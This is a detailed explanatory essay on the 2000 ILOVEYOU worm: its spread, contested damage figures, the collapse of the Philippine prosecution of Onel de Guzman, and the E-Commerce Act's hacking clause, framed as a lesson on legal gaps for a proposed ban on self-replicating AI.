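# The ILOVEYOU worm, the missing Philippine law, and what legal gaps mean for a ban on self-replicating AI

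## What did the ILOVEYOU worm do, and what does a state need before it can punish someone?

ILOVEYOU, or the Love Bug, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It spread around the world by email from Manila, starting on 4 May 2000. Investigators there soon settled on a suspect, Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old computer student. Philippine prosecutors dropped all charges that August, largely because no statute covered what he had done, and the law that the country passed in June could not apply to acts committed in May. The case is relevant to a much newer proposal for a worldwide ban on AI systems that make and run copies of themselves on other machines without a person's approval. Anyone who drafts such a ban has to consider what happens if one country lacks such a law.

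### One infected computer

The ILOVEYOU worm arrived by email, usually from someone the recipient knew. The subject line was ILOVEYOU, the message read "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me", and the attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ending .vbs marks a program in Visual Basic Script, a simple language that Windows could run directly. But Windows hid such endings by default, as the security writer Ducklin explains in *ILOVEYOU*, so most people saw what looked like a harmless text file.

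Nothing happened until the recipient opened the attachment. Then the worm ran through a fixed routine, which the computer scientist Bishop (2000), in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*, set out five days after the outbreak:

1. The worm saved three copies of itself on the hard disk and changed the Windows settings so that two of them would run whenever the computer started. Those two had names that looked like parts of Windows.
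2. It checked for a second program, a password stealer. If the machine lacked it, the worm changed the home page of Internet Explorer to a web address that held the stealer, under the reassuring name WIN-BUGSFIX.exe. The next time the user opened the browser, it would offer to save or run the file.
3. It opened Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and sent the love letter to the addresses in every address book. It kept a record of them, so that each person got one letter from that machine, and on later runs it wrote only to new contacts. (Through a programming error, an address book with a single entry got no letter at all.)
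4. It searched every disk within the computer's reach, shared network disks included, and replaced scripts, web files and JPEG pictures with copies of itself. It hid MP3 music files and put a copy of itself beside each one, under almost the same name.
5. Where it found the chat program mIRC, it left instructions there to send a copy to people who joined the user's chat channel.

The fourth step kept the worm going on machines that already had it. *When Love came to Town* (2000), by the antivirus researcher FitzGerald, describes how panicked users double-clicked on their "lost" music files and ran the worm over and over. Writing the worm didn't take great skill. Bishop saw no new technique in the program and thought it could have done far more damage.

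### Four acts

A prosecutor has to charge a person with a specific act, and the worm's routine described above includes four that the law may treat quite differently: copying itself, destroying files, overloading mail systems and taking passwords.

The program is a worm because it copies itself. It put working copies on machines without their owners' consent, although each owner had opened the attachment that started the process. Other people then altered the script and released their own versions, about thirty within a week by FitzGerald's count. One version was disguised as an invoice for a Mother's Day present for which the recipient had supposedly just paid about $300. Some of the versions circulating that May therefore had other authors, which would complicate any attempt to blame one man for the whole outbreak.

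The destruction of files is the easiest of the four to recognise as harm. The worm overwrote files with its own code, and Ducklin notes that victims could recover them only from a backup. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Congress's audit office, Brock (2000) reported that the worm damaged at least 1,000 files at NASA, some of which the agency never recovered.

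Mail systems broke down under the number of messages. Melissa, an email virus of 1999, had sent one message per address list and stopped at 50 addresses. The Love Bug sent a separate message to every address, with no upper limit. Brock reports about 3 million messages at the US Department of Health and Human Services, where some parts had email disrupted for as long as six days, and 7 million at the Veterans Health Administration, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak. Many organisations shut down their own email, including the British Parliament, which did so for several hours. The journalist Geoff White, in Computer Weekly's *Revealed*, argues that such shutdowns caused most of the damage. If he is right, much of the loss resulted from the victims' own sensible decisions, and a court would have to decide whether to hold the worm's author responsible for it.

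The worm's purpose was to steal passwords, but it mostly failed to do so. Of its four acts, this one most resembles ordinary theft. Where the password stealer ran, it would email stored user names and passwords out through a Philippine mail server. But the Philippine internet provider that hosted the stealer removed it early in the outbreak, and FitzGerald writes that the theft succeeded against few infected users.

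### How far it spread and what it cost

The worm spread westwards as offices opened. It began to multiply in East Asia during business hours on 4 May, and by nine in the morning in western Europe, mid-afternoon in Hong Kong, European offices were opening the letter too. American officials had a few hours' notice and made little use of it. Of the 20 federal agencies that Brock's office spoke to, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users. Seven escaped widespread infection, largely because they used mail software other than Outlook.

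The figures most accounts give for the worm, tens of millions of infections and about 10 billion dollars of damage, are not based on counts. The closest thing to a count comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects reports of computer attacks. *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000) gives more than 300,000 affected systems by the early afternoon of 4 May, American time. Four days later, CERT/CC (2000) had reports from more than 650 sites, covering more than 500,000 systems. That is a minimum, since most victims probably never reported to CERT/CC, but it is far below tens of millions.

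The larger number, 45 million, comes from Computer Economics, a California research firm, which was using it within a day or so. A writer in SunWorld (2000) doubted that the worm had gone from 1 million machines to 45 million in 24 hours while the press was full of warnings and antivirus companies were handing out fixes. The 45 million may also have been recipients rather than infected machines. The firm's analyst, Samir Bhavnani, spoke at the time of people who had received the email. Some later accounts give the same figure as the number of infected machines, though a person who received the email and deleted it was not infected.

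This problem also affects the money estimates. In BetaNews' *Love Bug Losses Estimated At $6.7 Bil, Still Mounting* (2000), Bhavnani explains that the firm took the number of recipients and "came up with a median impact number" for each. An error in either number therefore carries into the total. The firm later settled on $8.75 billion, the figure in Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001*. When John Leyden of The Register asked about the 2001 total in the same series, a spokesman for the firm said it was "not an audit" but "accurate", and would not say how accurate.

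According to SunWorld, only one other company, ICSA.net, gave the media damage figures. Brock told the Senate that initial estimates ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and that his office had no basis for choosing among them. He could report that the Department of Labor spent more than 1,600 staff hours and 1,200 contractor hours on recovery, and that the Veterans Health Administration, despite its 7 million messages, spent about 240 hours. These hour counts are solid, but they cover only a handful of American agencies, so they are not a basis for a worldwide estimate.

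So 10 billion dollars is best read as the top of a range of guesses. The uncertainty doesn't matter much for the legal question, because even by the lowest estimate the worm did serious harm in many countries at once, and that was enough to bring the FBI to Manila within days.

### Onel de Guzman

Investigators followed the stolen passwords to a Philippine email address and then to an apartment in Manila. The National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), the Philippine agency in charge of the case, held Reonel Ramones, a bank employee who lived there with de Guzman's sister, but had to release him for lack of evidence. Attention then moved to de Guzman, who had lived in the same apartment.

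De Guzman had studied at AMA Computer College. According to The Irish Times' *College tries to distance itself from central `Love Bug' suspect*, he did not stand out there except in assembly language, a way of programming close to the machine's own instructions, in which he took a rare first place. He also belonged to GRAMMERSoft, an underground group that wrote software for small businesses and sold ready-made thesis projects to other students. In February 2000 he proposed a thesis of his own, titled "Email Password Sender Trojan", on a program to steal other people's internet passwords. (A Trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one.) It would let users "spend more time on Internet without paying" (quoted in Villa and Bagares, 2000, *AMA thesis writer wanted free surfing on Internet*). People then dialled in by telephone and paid for their time online, and de Guzman thought the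 price too high. The dean of computer science wrote "This is illegal" on the proposal, added that the college did not produce burglars, and rejected it. De Guzman left without a degree.

On 11 May he appeared in dark glasses before a crowd of reporters and let his lawyer, Ronaldo Quimbo, do most of the talking. He said that access to the internet should be free, but did not say directly whether he had written the worm. Asked whether he might have released it by accident, he answered, "It is possible." Bickers reported in *LOVE BUG PROBE* (2000) that the police did not believe him and thought he was trying to escape responsibility.

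De Guzman said no more until 2019, when Geoff White tracked him down at a phone repair stall in a Manila shopping mall. There he admitted that he had made the worm alone, White reports in the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*. An earlier version had only stolen passwords, and de Guzman had sent it to people he met in Philippine chat rooms because he needed passwords that worked locally. In the spring of 2000 he added code that mailed copies to everyone in the address book. He chose the love letter because, he said, many people want love. He sent the new version to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. His mother later told him that the police were looking for a hacker, and she hid his computer.

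He still maintains that he never meant the worm to spread worldwide, and that he was surprised when it reached the United States and Europe. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his story, because he deliberately made the worm spread, chose a bait that would work on nearly anyone, and sent the first copy abroad. But he was a student who wanted free internet time, and a worldwide panic would not have helped him get it. Perhaps he did not think about what would happen once every recipient sent the worm on to everyone they knew. His account is one man's recollection after nineteen years, but it does rule out an accidental release.

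### What a state needs before it can punish

Even if a court had heard this confession in May 2000, a state would have had to meet several other legal requirements before it could punish him.

Under the *legality principle*, a state may punish someone only for an act that was a crime under the law when the person did it. The dean's note on the thesis, "This is illegal," was an opinion most people would have shared, but a judge needs a statute that describes the act and sets a penalty for it.

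A legislature also cannot always fix the problem by passing a law afterwards. An *ex post facto law* is a criminal law that a state applies to acts from before the law existed, and the Philippine constitution forbids such laws. If releasing a worm becomes a crime in June, prosecutors can charge someone who releases one in July but not someone who released one in May.

A prosecutor must also prove the *intent element*, the state of mind that the offence requires. The NBI's chief investigator, Nelson Bartolome, guessed early on that the worm's creators had released it deliberately but had not expected the damage. On those facts, a statute against deliberately releasing a harmful program would apply, but one that requires an intent to destroy data might not. An accidental release would fall outside both, unless the law also punished carelessness. De Guzman's "It is possible" therefore had some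 value as a defence, whether or not the police believed it.

This section has so far covered one state and a suspect in its own territory. Many of the Love Bug's victims lived in other countries, and what their governments can do depends on three more concepts.

*Extraterritorial jurisdiction* is a state's claim to apply its criminal law to acts committed outside its territory. For example, a country whose ministries lost files to the worm might claim that its computer-crime law covers the man who released it in Manila. That claim would give its courts the power to try him, but the country would not have him in custody while he remained in Manila.

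The country would normally request his extradition, which means asking the Philippines to arrest him and hand him over. FitzGerald, writing barely a week after the outbreak, already mentions talk of extradition. Most states hand over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries, a requirement called *dual criminality*. Quimbo described a situation in which this requirement would block a request. *PHILIPPINES* (Bickers, 2000) quotes him citing legal experts, some of them in the Philippine Department of Justice, who said that certain uses of a computer were punishable in other jurisdictions but not in the Philippines. Britain and the United States, for example, had already convicted people for spreading malicious programs.

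*Mutual legal assistance* is formal help between states in gathering evidence for a criminal case. Police forces also often help each other informally, and Villa and Bagares report that FBI agents in Manila made their own copies of the diskettes in the case. But an American prosecutor who wanted a Manila internet provider to hand over its customer records for a trial would usually go through an official request from one government to the other. Some states apply the dual criminality test to these requests too, at least when they involve a search.

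If any of these requirements goes unmet, a harmful act may go unpunished, and people then speak loosely of a legal gap. The phrase covers three different situations, which call for different remedies:

- In an *offence gap*, no offence fits the act. A penal code that knows only the theft of things and damage to things may have nothing to say about a flood of email.
- In a *person gap*, the law does contain a fitting offence, but no person meets its terms. Suppose that the statute punishes whoever knowingly releases a worm, and the worm got out by mistake.
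- In a *reach gap*, some state has a fitting law and a suspect who meets its terms, but cannot get hold of him, because he lives in a country that will not hand him over.

When one country has an offence gap, the dual criminality requirement creates a reach gap for every other country that wants to try one of its residents, however good those other countries' laws are.

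## Why were the charges against Onel de Guzman dropped?

Prosecutors rejected the NBI's two accusations against de Guzman for different reasons. The first was under a statute on credit cards and other "access devices", which they held did not apply to hacking. The second was theft, which had long been a crime under the penal code, but they found the NBI's evidence inadequate. Most accounts are only half right, because they attribute the dismissal solely to the lack of a Philippine law against what he did. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, a Voice of America report from the week of the dismissal, writes that the country had the suspect and the evidence, but could not apply its new law retroactively to May. Malibiran (2008), in *Are We Ready for Another Love Bug?*, a long article in a Philippine law journal, blames "a lack of law" and expressly rules out a lack of evidence.

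### From the raid to the dismissal

The NBI had never investigated a computer crime, and it started without knowing which offence it was investigating. "We have no law on this so we are looking for a law," its director, Federico Opinion, told reporters shortly before the raid, according to The Philippine Star's *'Love Bug' hackers fall* (2000). A Justice Department source told the paper that only malicious mischief, an old offence of damaging property, came close to covering the case.

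At about 4 p.m. on 8 May, 16 agents and three US Embassy representatives entered the apartment in Manila. They found no computer, but cables and cut telephone wires suggested that one had been there. An agent said that the residents had apparently expected the visit. This fits de Guzman's later story that his mother hid the machine. The agents did find 17 diskettes, some telephones and computer accessories, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*.

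The agents detained Reonel Ramones, who lived there, and on 9 May the NBI charged him under Republic Act 8484, the Congress of the Philippines' *Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998*. Prosecutors released him the same day but ordered him to return on 19 May to answer the charge, according to Reuters' *Philippine Prosecutors Set 'Love Bug' Suspect Free* (2000). By 12 May an official on the case had admitted to Voice of America (2000) that the evidence against Ramones was "not sufficient". Officials still had no computer, and they feared that someone had destroyed vital evidence since the outbreak.

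Then the Justice Department's chief state counsel, Elmer Bautista, concluded in a memorandum to the secretary of justice that the Act did not apply. Teves (2000), in *Philippines seek cybercrime law*, reports that the Associated Press obtained the memorandum on 17 May. Porcalla (2000), in *DOJ to NBI*, quotes Bautista as finding nothing in the Act about computer hacking, "either expressly or impliedly". Bautista accepted that a hacker might use access codes, but he argued that the Act punishes only the credit card impostor, who intends to defraud, and not the hacker, who intends "to destroy files". The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules* reports that the NBI said it would not question this decision. According to Porcalla, the NBI planned to charge de Guzman with malicious mischief instead.

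In early June the NBI asked for a second extension, of five days, to finish its report. *NBI delays probe on 'Love Bug' a second time* (2000), in The Philippine Star, reports that Archimedes Manabat, a senior state prosecutor, agreed but warned that there would be no third. Around the same time another senior prosecutor, Jaafar Dimaampao, declared the case against Ramones closed and admitted that no law applied. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, investigators had also failed to produce the evidence that a court had ordered.

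On 29 June the NBI filed a complaint accusing de Guzman of theft and, despite Bautista's memorandum, of violating Republic Act 8484. "We believe now that we have a good case against him," Opinion said. Reuters' *Suspect Charged in Love Bug Case* (2000) lists the evidence: de Guzman's thesis proposal, logs from Philippine internet companies, and a diskette with a program similar to the worm. Investigators had also identified four hacked accounts used to spread the worm at Sky Internet, a Philippine provider, and two addresses at another provider that received the stolen passwords.

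The NBI filed a complaint against de Guzman, which newspapers reported as a "charge". Justice Department prosecutors review such complaints first, reading submissions from both sides to decide whether the evidence justifies a case in court. On 21 August they decided that it did not. According to CBS News, they found that the credit card law did not apply to computer hacking and that the investigators had not presented adequate evidence of theft.

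The prosecutors' written resolution would show exactly what they found missing, but it is not public, and in March 2021 the Philippine Department of Justice (2021) refused a request for a copy. The prosecutors' reasoning is therefore known only from short press reports and from Bautista's memorandum, which he wrote three months before the resolution, while the NBI was still investigating. The statutes are public, so anyone can check how well they fit the worm's four acts.

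### Was a stolen password an "access device"?

Republic Act 8484, as it stood in 2000 (Congress amended it in 2019), covered at most one of the four acts, the theft of passwords. None of its provisions concerned programs that copy themselves, the destruction of data or a flood of email.

Much of the Act deals with credit cards. Section 9 forbids, among other things, printing a customer's card on two sales slips and writing a false approval number on a slip. But the Act defines "access device" far more broadly. The definition begins with "any card, plate, code, account number", continues through serial numbers and personal identification numbers, and ends with any "other means of account access that can be used to obtain money, good, services" or anything else of value. A dial-up password is a code that gives access to an account, and it obtains a service, time online, that subscribers had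 to pay for. Reuters described the Act as covering passwords "specifically for credit cards and bank transactions", but the definition contains no such limit.

A stolen password would also count as an "unauthorized access device", since that term includes any access device that is stolen or that someone obtained with intent to defraud. Three paragraphs of section 9 then come into play:

- Paragraph (c) forbids using an unauthorized access device with intent to defraud. A person who goes online with someone else's password, and leaves the subscriber or the provider to bear the cost, arguably does just that.
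- Paragraph (j) forbids obtaining anything of value through an access device, either with intent to defraud or "with intent to gain and fleeing thereafter". Nobody flees from a dial-up connection in any ordinary sense, so a prosecutor would again have had to prove intent to defraud.
- Paragraph (k) forbids possessing an access device, or any medium that has one written on it, without authority from its owner or from the company that issued it. It doesn't mention intent at all. A list of other people's passwords on a diskette would seem to be enough.

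Section 14 would have made intent easier to prove. It treats unauthorised possession of an access device as *prima facie* evidence of a plan to use it for fraud, so a court may infer the plan unless the defendant produces evidence against it. Under section 12, a failed attempt carries half or two-thirds of the normal penalty, depending on how far the offender got. Whoever wrote the password stealer might therefore still have been punished, even though the program was removed from its host early enough to protect most victims.

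The passages of Bautista's memorandum that the press quoted do not directly answer any of this. His claim about what hackers intend is a generalisation, and it fits the overwriting of picture files much better than the theft of passwords. De Guzman's thesis proposal said the aim of his program was free time on the internet. An NBI officer quoted in E-Commerce Times' *‘Love Bug’ Suspect To Be Charged* said that de Guzman had stolen passwords "to avail of free Internet use". If that was the aim, the provider lost the price of a service through deception, which is close to the ordinary meaning of fraud. The worm was still a means of stealing passwords even though it also destroyed files. Bautista also argued entirely from intent, which paragraph (k) does not require.

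A better argument for his conclusion is that Philippine courts read criminal statutes narrowly and resolve doubts about the wording in favour of the accused. The Act's declared purpose was to protect people who use access devices "in commercial transactions", and sources told The Philippine Star in June that legislators had never meant it to cover intrusions into the internet. Malibiran also thinks the Act is hard to apply more broadly. He tests section 9 against phishing, which tricks people into giving up their account details, and accepts that some of what phishers collect meets the definition of an access device. But he argues that the relevant paragraphs mostly punish what a person does with a device after getting it and don't cover the taking itself.

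For the Love Bug, this means that sending out a password stealer was probably not an offence under section 9, or at most an attempt at one, while keeping or using the passwords might have been. The NBI therefore needed proof that de Guzman himself had kept or used them, but it did not have his computer, which would have been the most useful evidence. Its best lead was the four hacked Sky Internet accounts, because whoever released the worm had used accounts that belonged to other people. But the connection led back to the telephone line of an apartment with several residents. At the time of the raid, when investigators still suspected another resident, a source in the investigation told The Philippine Star, "Anybody could have used that computer."

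A prosecutor could have argued in good faith, from its text alone, that the Act covered the passwords. Bautista gave a weak reason for rejecting that view, although a cautious court might well have reached the same result. Even if a court had accepted the prosecutor's reading, the charge could have failed for lack of proof.

A conviction would not have brought the sentence that newspapers mentioned either. The Los Angeles Times gave a maximum of 20 years in prison. Ryu (2000), in *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment*, and Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* both wrote that de Guzman faced that much. But section 10 of the Act has three levels:

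| Offence under section 9 | Prison term |
|---|---|
| First offence, most paragraphs, including (c), (j) and (k) | 6 to 10 years |
| First offence, paragraphs (a) and (f): counterfeit devices and the equipment for making them | 10 to 12 years |
| Any offence after an earlier conviction under section 9 | 12 to 20 years |

Reuters gave a range of 6 to 20 years, from the minimum for the first level to the maximum for the last. Only a repeat offender could get 20 years for a single offence, and no report mentions an earlier conviction for de Guzman. Under the paragraphs that best fitted his case, the maximum was ten years for each offence, with a fine of 10,000 pesos or twice the value he obtained, whichever was greater. For an attempt he had begun but not completed, the maximum was half that.

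### Theft

Article 308 of the Revised Penal Code, in force since 1932, defines theft as taking another person's personal property without consent, with intent to gain, and without violence against people or force upon things. This could cover only the passwords, or the internet time they gave access to. The worm took nothing from anyone by copying itself or overloading a mail server, and destroying a file is not taking it in any ordinary sense.

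It is not obvious that a password can be stolen, because its owner still has it after someone copies it. Malibiran argues that personal information falls outside article 308 because it has no physical existence. He relies on a 2006 judgment about the alleged theft of international telephone calls, in which a division of the Supreme Court held that, as a general rule, only things with a material existence can be stolen. But the full court reconsidered that case in *Luis Marcos P. Laurel vs. Hon. Zeus C. Abrogar* (Ynares-Santiago, 2009) and reached the opposite conclusion. According to a later Supreme Court judgment, excerpted on the case-law site Lawyerly, the 2009 ruling held that property may be "tangible or intangible" as long as someone can appropriate it, and that this was settled law even before the Revised Penal Code. A telephone company's service therefore counted as property that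 could be stolen.

Both rulings came after August 2000, and neither was about the internet. But the 2009 decision makes it hard to argue that Philippine law could not cover the theft of a service. A prosecutor could have described the stolen property as Sky Internet's service, which the company sold by subscription, and avoided the question of whether anyone can "take" a password. The person who requested the resolution in 2021 gave a case title that names Sky Internet and the NBI as the parties opposing de Guzman, so the NBI seems to have had a victim whose service could be stolen.

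The NBI lacked proof that de Guzman had stolen any passwords. His thesis proposal showed that he had wanted to steal them and had written down how, but not that he had done it. The logs led only to a telephone line. The diskette was even less help, because it pointed partly to someone else. Teves reports that it contained a second virus, and that the head of the NBI's computer crime division, Efren Meneses, thought a friend of de Guzman's, Michael Buen, might have written it. (Buen denied any role in the worm, and the NBI ended up saying that de Guzman had acted alone.) Porcalla mentions a report of 2,000 stolen passwords, but no article on the complaint describes a victim whose password investigators had traced to de Guzman. A hard disk containing those passwords might have provided the missing proof.

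The prosecutors may also have doubted his motive. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, they found no evidence that de Guzman wanted to earn money from the worm. If that was their reason, they took a narrow view of "intent to gain", because article 308 doesn't mention money and a person who gets a paid service for nothing has gained something. De Guzman did not see it as stealing. According to an account reproduced in Schneier's *Interview with the Author of the 2000 Love Bug Virus*, he reasoned that subscribers lost nothing when someone else shared their password. The flaw, according to the same account, is that the provider had to serve two people for the price of one.

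The prosecutors' finding on the evidence may have rested partly on a view of the law. But going by their known statements, the theft charge failed because they lacked the proof to bring it to court, not because the law lacked an offence to charge. A new statute would not have recovered de Guzman's computer, and the same lack of proof could have defeated a charge under a perfectly drafted law against worms.

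### Malicious mischief, which the NBI never charged

Lawyers had suggested a charge of malicious mischief from the start. The Justice Department source proposed it at the time of the raid, in mid-May the NBI planned to file it, and in June E-Commerce Times still expected it. Yet the complaint that Reuters describes alleges only theft and violations of the Access Devices Act. The NBI doesn't seem to have explained why it changed its plan, but the wording of the penal code suggests some reasons.

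Under article 327, a person commits malicious mischief by deliberately damaging another's property in a way that does not amount to arson or a similar crime. Philippine courts also require that the offender did the damage merely for the sake of damaging.

Of the worm's four acts, the destruction of files fits best. The word "damage" is fairly broad. Malibiran cites a Philippine appeal court case to show that it includes defacing a house, and by that standard a family photograph overwritten with computer code seems to count as damaged. A defence lawyer could reply that a legislature in 1930 cannot have been thinking of data, an argument Malibiran makes about attacks that overload a network. He also maintains that such attacks obstruct a system without destroying anything, and that reasoning would apply equally to the mail servers that the Love Bug swamped. The penal code's closest match for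 the worm's ability to copy itself is article 328, which punishes anyone who spreads an infection among cattle.

The third element would have been the hardest to prove. The worm overwrote files to replace them with copies of itself, and its author wanted passwords. The destruction was part of how the worm spread, and de Guzman apparently did not want it for its own sake. If he released the worm by accident, a possibility his lawyer's remarks left open, the first element was missing as well.

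If Bautista was right that hackers intend to destroy files, malicious mischief was the natural charge. But the strongest evidence of de Guzman's intentions was his thesis proposal, which was about getting something for free and would have undermined a claim that he acted from pure malice. The NBI instead chose charges that fit this evidence, theft and violation of the Access Devices Act, and had to hope that the Justice Department would change its mind about the Act.

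A charge of malicious mischief would have achieved little in any case. Article 329 punishes ordinary mischief causing more than 1,000 pesos of damage with *arresto mayor*, a jail term of at most six months, no matter how much the victims lost. Porcalla reports a maximum of six years, which matches article 330, on damage to railways and to telegraph or telephone lines. But the worm did not damage the lines, and Malibiran reads the article as protecting only the physical network.

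### The attempt to revive the case

Two days after the dismissal, de Guzman told reporters that job offers were coming in from home and abroad, according to Reuters (2000). He also wanted to finish his studies and make something "educational" this time.

In early September the NBI asked the Justice Department to reinstate the charges, arguing that prosecutors had ignored the use of the virus to break into computer systems, as The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man* reports. Opinion's main argument was that de Guzman "used an unauthorised access device, the use of which is prohibited", according to BBC News' *Plea to revive Love Bug charges* (2000). (The BBC article also refers to de Guzman's arrest, but the NBI had arrested Ramones.) Opinion conceded that prosecutors normally applied the Act to credit card fraud, but insisted that it also covered people who stole computer passwords.

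The definition of an access device supports him on that point, but he did not address intent. Paragraph (c) forbids using an unauthorized device only when the user intends to defraud. He might have done better with paragraph (n), which does not mention fraud. It forbids using a device issued to someone else to carry out a transaction in order to receive something of value, so he would have had to persuade the department that logging on to the internet is a transaction. Opinion did tell reporters that de Guzman had clearly meant to profit, but according to Computable he declined to explain how. The reports mention no new evidence, and without any, the theft charge was no stronger than it had been in August.

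The request was apparently still pending eight months later. In The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001), Meneses says that de Guzman's lawyer had yet to submit his final argument and that the case would be ready for decision that month. The article refers to a court, but the reporter most likely meant the Justice Department, because prosecutors had dismissed the complaint before it reached a court.

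No decision on the request seems to have become public, so the department may have refused it or let it lapse. The case did not go to trial. By May 2003 de Guzman was reportedly selling and repairing mobile phones in a Manila mall, according to The Philippine Star's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003). Ricardo Diaz, who headed the NBI's Interpol office, told the paper that the FBI still hoped to have him tried in the United States. Asked about the Philippines, Diaz said "Our law is not retroactive" and did not mention the theft charge or the missing computer.

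## What did the E-Commerce Act change, and was it rushed?

When Diaz said that Philippine law was not retroactive, he meant Republic Act 8792, the Electronic Commerce Act. President Joseph Estrada signed it on 14 June 2000, six weeks after the outbreak, and it was the first Philippine statute to make hacking and spreading computer viruses crimes. The Senate had already approved a clause against computer viruses on 10 April, more than three weeks before the outbreak, but the worm explains why Congress finished the law when it did. Most accounts present the law as a response to the worm. Geronimo Sy writes in the Philippine Law Journal that the virus pushed Congress to pass it, and according to Computerworld's *Cyber Laws Emerge, but Slowly* (2000), it took more than $8 billion of damage for the law to come about.

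### A trade law with one clause on hacking

Most of *Republic Act No. 8792* (Congress of the Philippines, 2000) has nothing to do with crime. It gives electronic documents and signatures the same legal force as paper ones, lets people make contracts by email, and sets rules for deciding when and where a message counts as sent. It also orders government offices to accept electronic documents within two years and includes a chapter on shipping papers. The bill's sponsor, Senator Ramon Magsaysay Jr., said in an interview for *Congress to add more teeth to E-Commerce Bill* (Ocampo, 2000) that the law was needed because Philippine courts still used rules from the 1930s, which called for written documents and real signatures.

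The crimes come near the end, in section 33, between the rules on who may open an electronic file and the rules on which ministries will carry out the Act. Section 33(a) punishes "hacking or cracking", which covers two kinds of conduct:

- "unauthorized access into or interference in" a computer system, a server or a communication system;
- any access "in order to corrupt, alter, steal, or destroy", using a computer and without the owner's knowledge and consent.

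The clause then adds that hacking includes "the introduction of computer viruses and the like", and ends by listing the results: damage or changes to electronic data, or its theft or loss. The penalty is six months to three years in prison and a fine. The fine starts at 100,000 pesos (about $2,350 at the time) and can rise to an amount "commensurate to the damage incurred".

If this clause had been in force on 4 May, it would have covered far more of what the worm did than the laws the NBI could use.

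The destruction of files fits the Act best. The Act defines an electronic data message as information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic means, so a photograph on a hard disk counts as well as an email. A prosecutor would not have had to prove that someone destroyed the files just to cause damage, the element that made malicious mischief a poor fit.

The theft of passwords fits almost as well. A stored password is also electronic information, and the clause covers stealing it without requiring that it be property or that the thief intended to gain. But the password stealer failed on most machines, and the Act, unlike the credit-card law (section 12), has no rule on attempts. The prosecutor would have needed at least one victim whose password the program had taken, or would have had to rely on the unauthorized access itself.

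Flooding a mail server is "interference" in a computer system in any ordinary sense of the word. A defence lawyer could reply that the clause requires the corruption or loss of data, and that a message which arrives two days late is not lost. That reply depends on whether the requirement applies to every kind of hacking or only to the virus offence. The clause can be read either way, because the words about results come directly after the words about viruses.

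The same doubt affects whether section 33(a) covers self-copying. The Love Bug was certainly "a virus or the like", and it destroyed data wherever it ran. But if the words about results apply to the whole clause, the section might not cover a worm that only copied itself, even onto a million machines. A court could still apply the section by treating each unwanted copy as an alteration of the data on the machine, which is a stretch but not absurd.

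The clause's wording on unauthorized access and interference doesn't mention intent. Philippine courts often convict under special statutes (criminal laws outside the penal code) without proof of an evil purpose, as long as the accused knowingly did the forbidden act. De Guzman could not have escaped conviction by saying that he only wanted free internet time, but an accidental release would probably still have been a defence.

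### Why the Act could not apply to de Guzman

De Guzman had released the worm by 4 May, and the Act took effect in June. (The exact day is slightly uncertain. A wire story that Knowles (2000), in *Philippine president signs e-commerce law*, reposted says that it took effect immediately. DigitalFilipino's *Salient Features of Republic Act 8792*, a guide by a lobbyist for the law, gives 19 June, which fits better with the Act's own rule that it had to appear in print first.)

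The constitution's ban on ex post facto laws therefore protected de Guzman, and the Revised Penal Code also allows no penalty for a felony unless a law had already prescribed it. Congress did not test either rule, since nothing in the Act applies it to earlier conduct. A month before the signing, The Philippine Star's *Solons scrambling to outlaw hacking* (2000) reported that whoever had released the Love Bug would be immune from any new law. No court had to rule on the point, because the NBI did not accuse de Guzman under the Act.

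The ban on retroactive punishment concerns what a person did and when he did it, and de Guzman's own part was over in early May. A prosecutor could have argued that part of the "introduction of computer viruses" happened under the new law, since old copies of the worm went on infecting computers after 19 June, but de Guzman had no means of calling those copies back. Logging on with a stolen password in July would have been a new act and clearly unauthorized access, but no report accuses him of it.

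The constitution doesn't let Congress punish people retroactively, because a legislature that could punish someone in June for what he did in May could do the same to a journalist or a political opponent. The ban applies even to a man whose dean had warned him, though that may seem too generous.

### Was it rushed?

Cutler writes in her Voice of America report that the e-commerce bill had come before Congress four years earlier and stalled, partly because legislators did not understand it. That history is hard to reconcile with the idea of an emergency law.

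The second half of this claim is well supported. Magsaysay told Ocampo that more than 16 senators had questioned him and found the concept confusing, and that one of them, Teofisto Guingona, said he would be happy to understand half of the bill. The four-year figure is harder to support. Magsaysay said the work began in May 1998. Representative Leandro Verceles filed the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Providing for an Electronic Commerce Law and for Other Purposes* (1999) on 19 March that year. The Senate bill that became the Act dates only from February 2000, although it replaced an earlier one, according to a note on a copy of the Philippine Senate's *Electronic Commerce Act*.

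Cutler's source may have been thinking of the United Nations, whose General Assembly adopted a Model Law on Electronic Commerce in December 1996 as a template for national laws. The Philippine bill follows it closely, so its trade provisions could be traced back nearly four years. But the Model Law covers documents and contracts and creates no crimes, and the hacking clause was a Philippine addition. In the draft attached to the Philippine Senate's *Committee Report No. 179* (2000), the definition of hacking and the list of penalties are among the passages that end with the letters "NU", apparently to mark text that did not come from the UN model. In their explanatory note to the bill, the senators promise growth in trade and do not mention hacking.

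The clause went through four versions, and comparing them is the best way to see what the worm changed:

| Version | What counts as hacking | Names viruses? | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill as filed, 15 February 2000 | Unauthorized access or interference, or any access in order to corrupt, destroy, alter or steal data | No | 6 months to 3 years |
| Senate bill as passed, 10 April | Unauthorized access or interference that results in damage to data or its theft or loss | Yes | 6 months to 3 years |
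| House bill, on the floor from mid-May | Same as the February Senate bill | No | 6 months to 3 years |
| The Act, 14 June | The February and April wordings combined | Yes | 6 months to 3 years |

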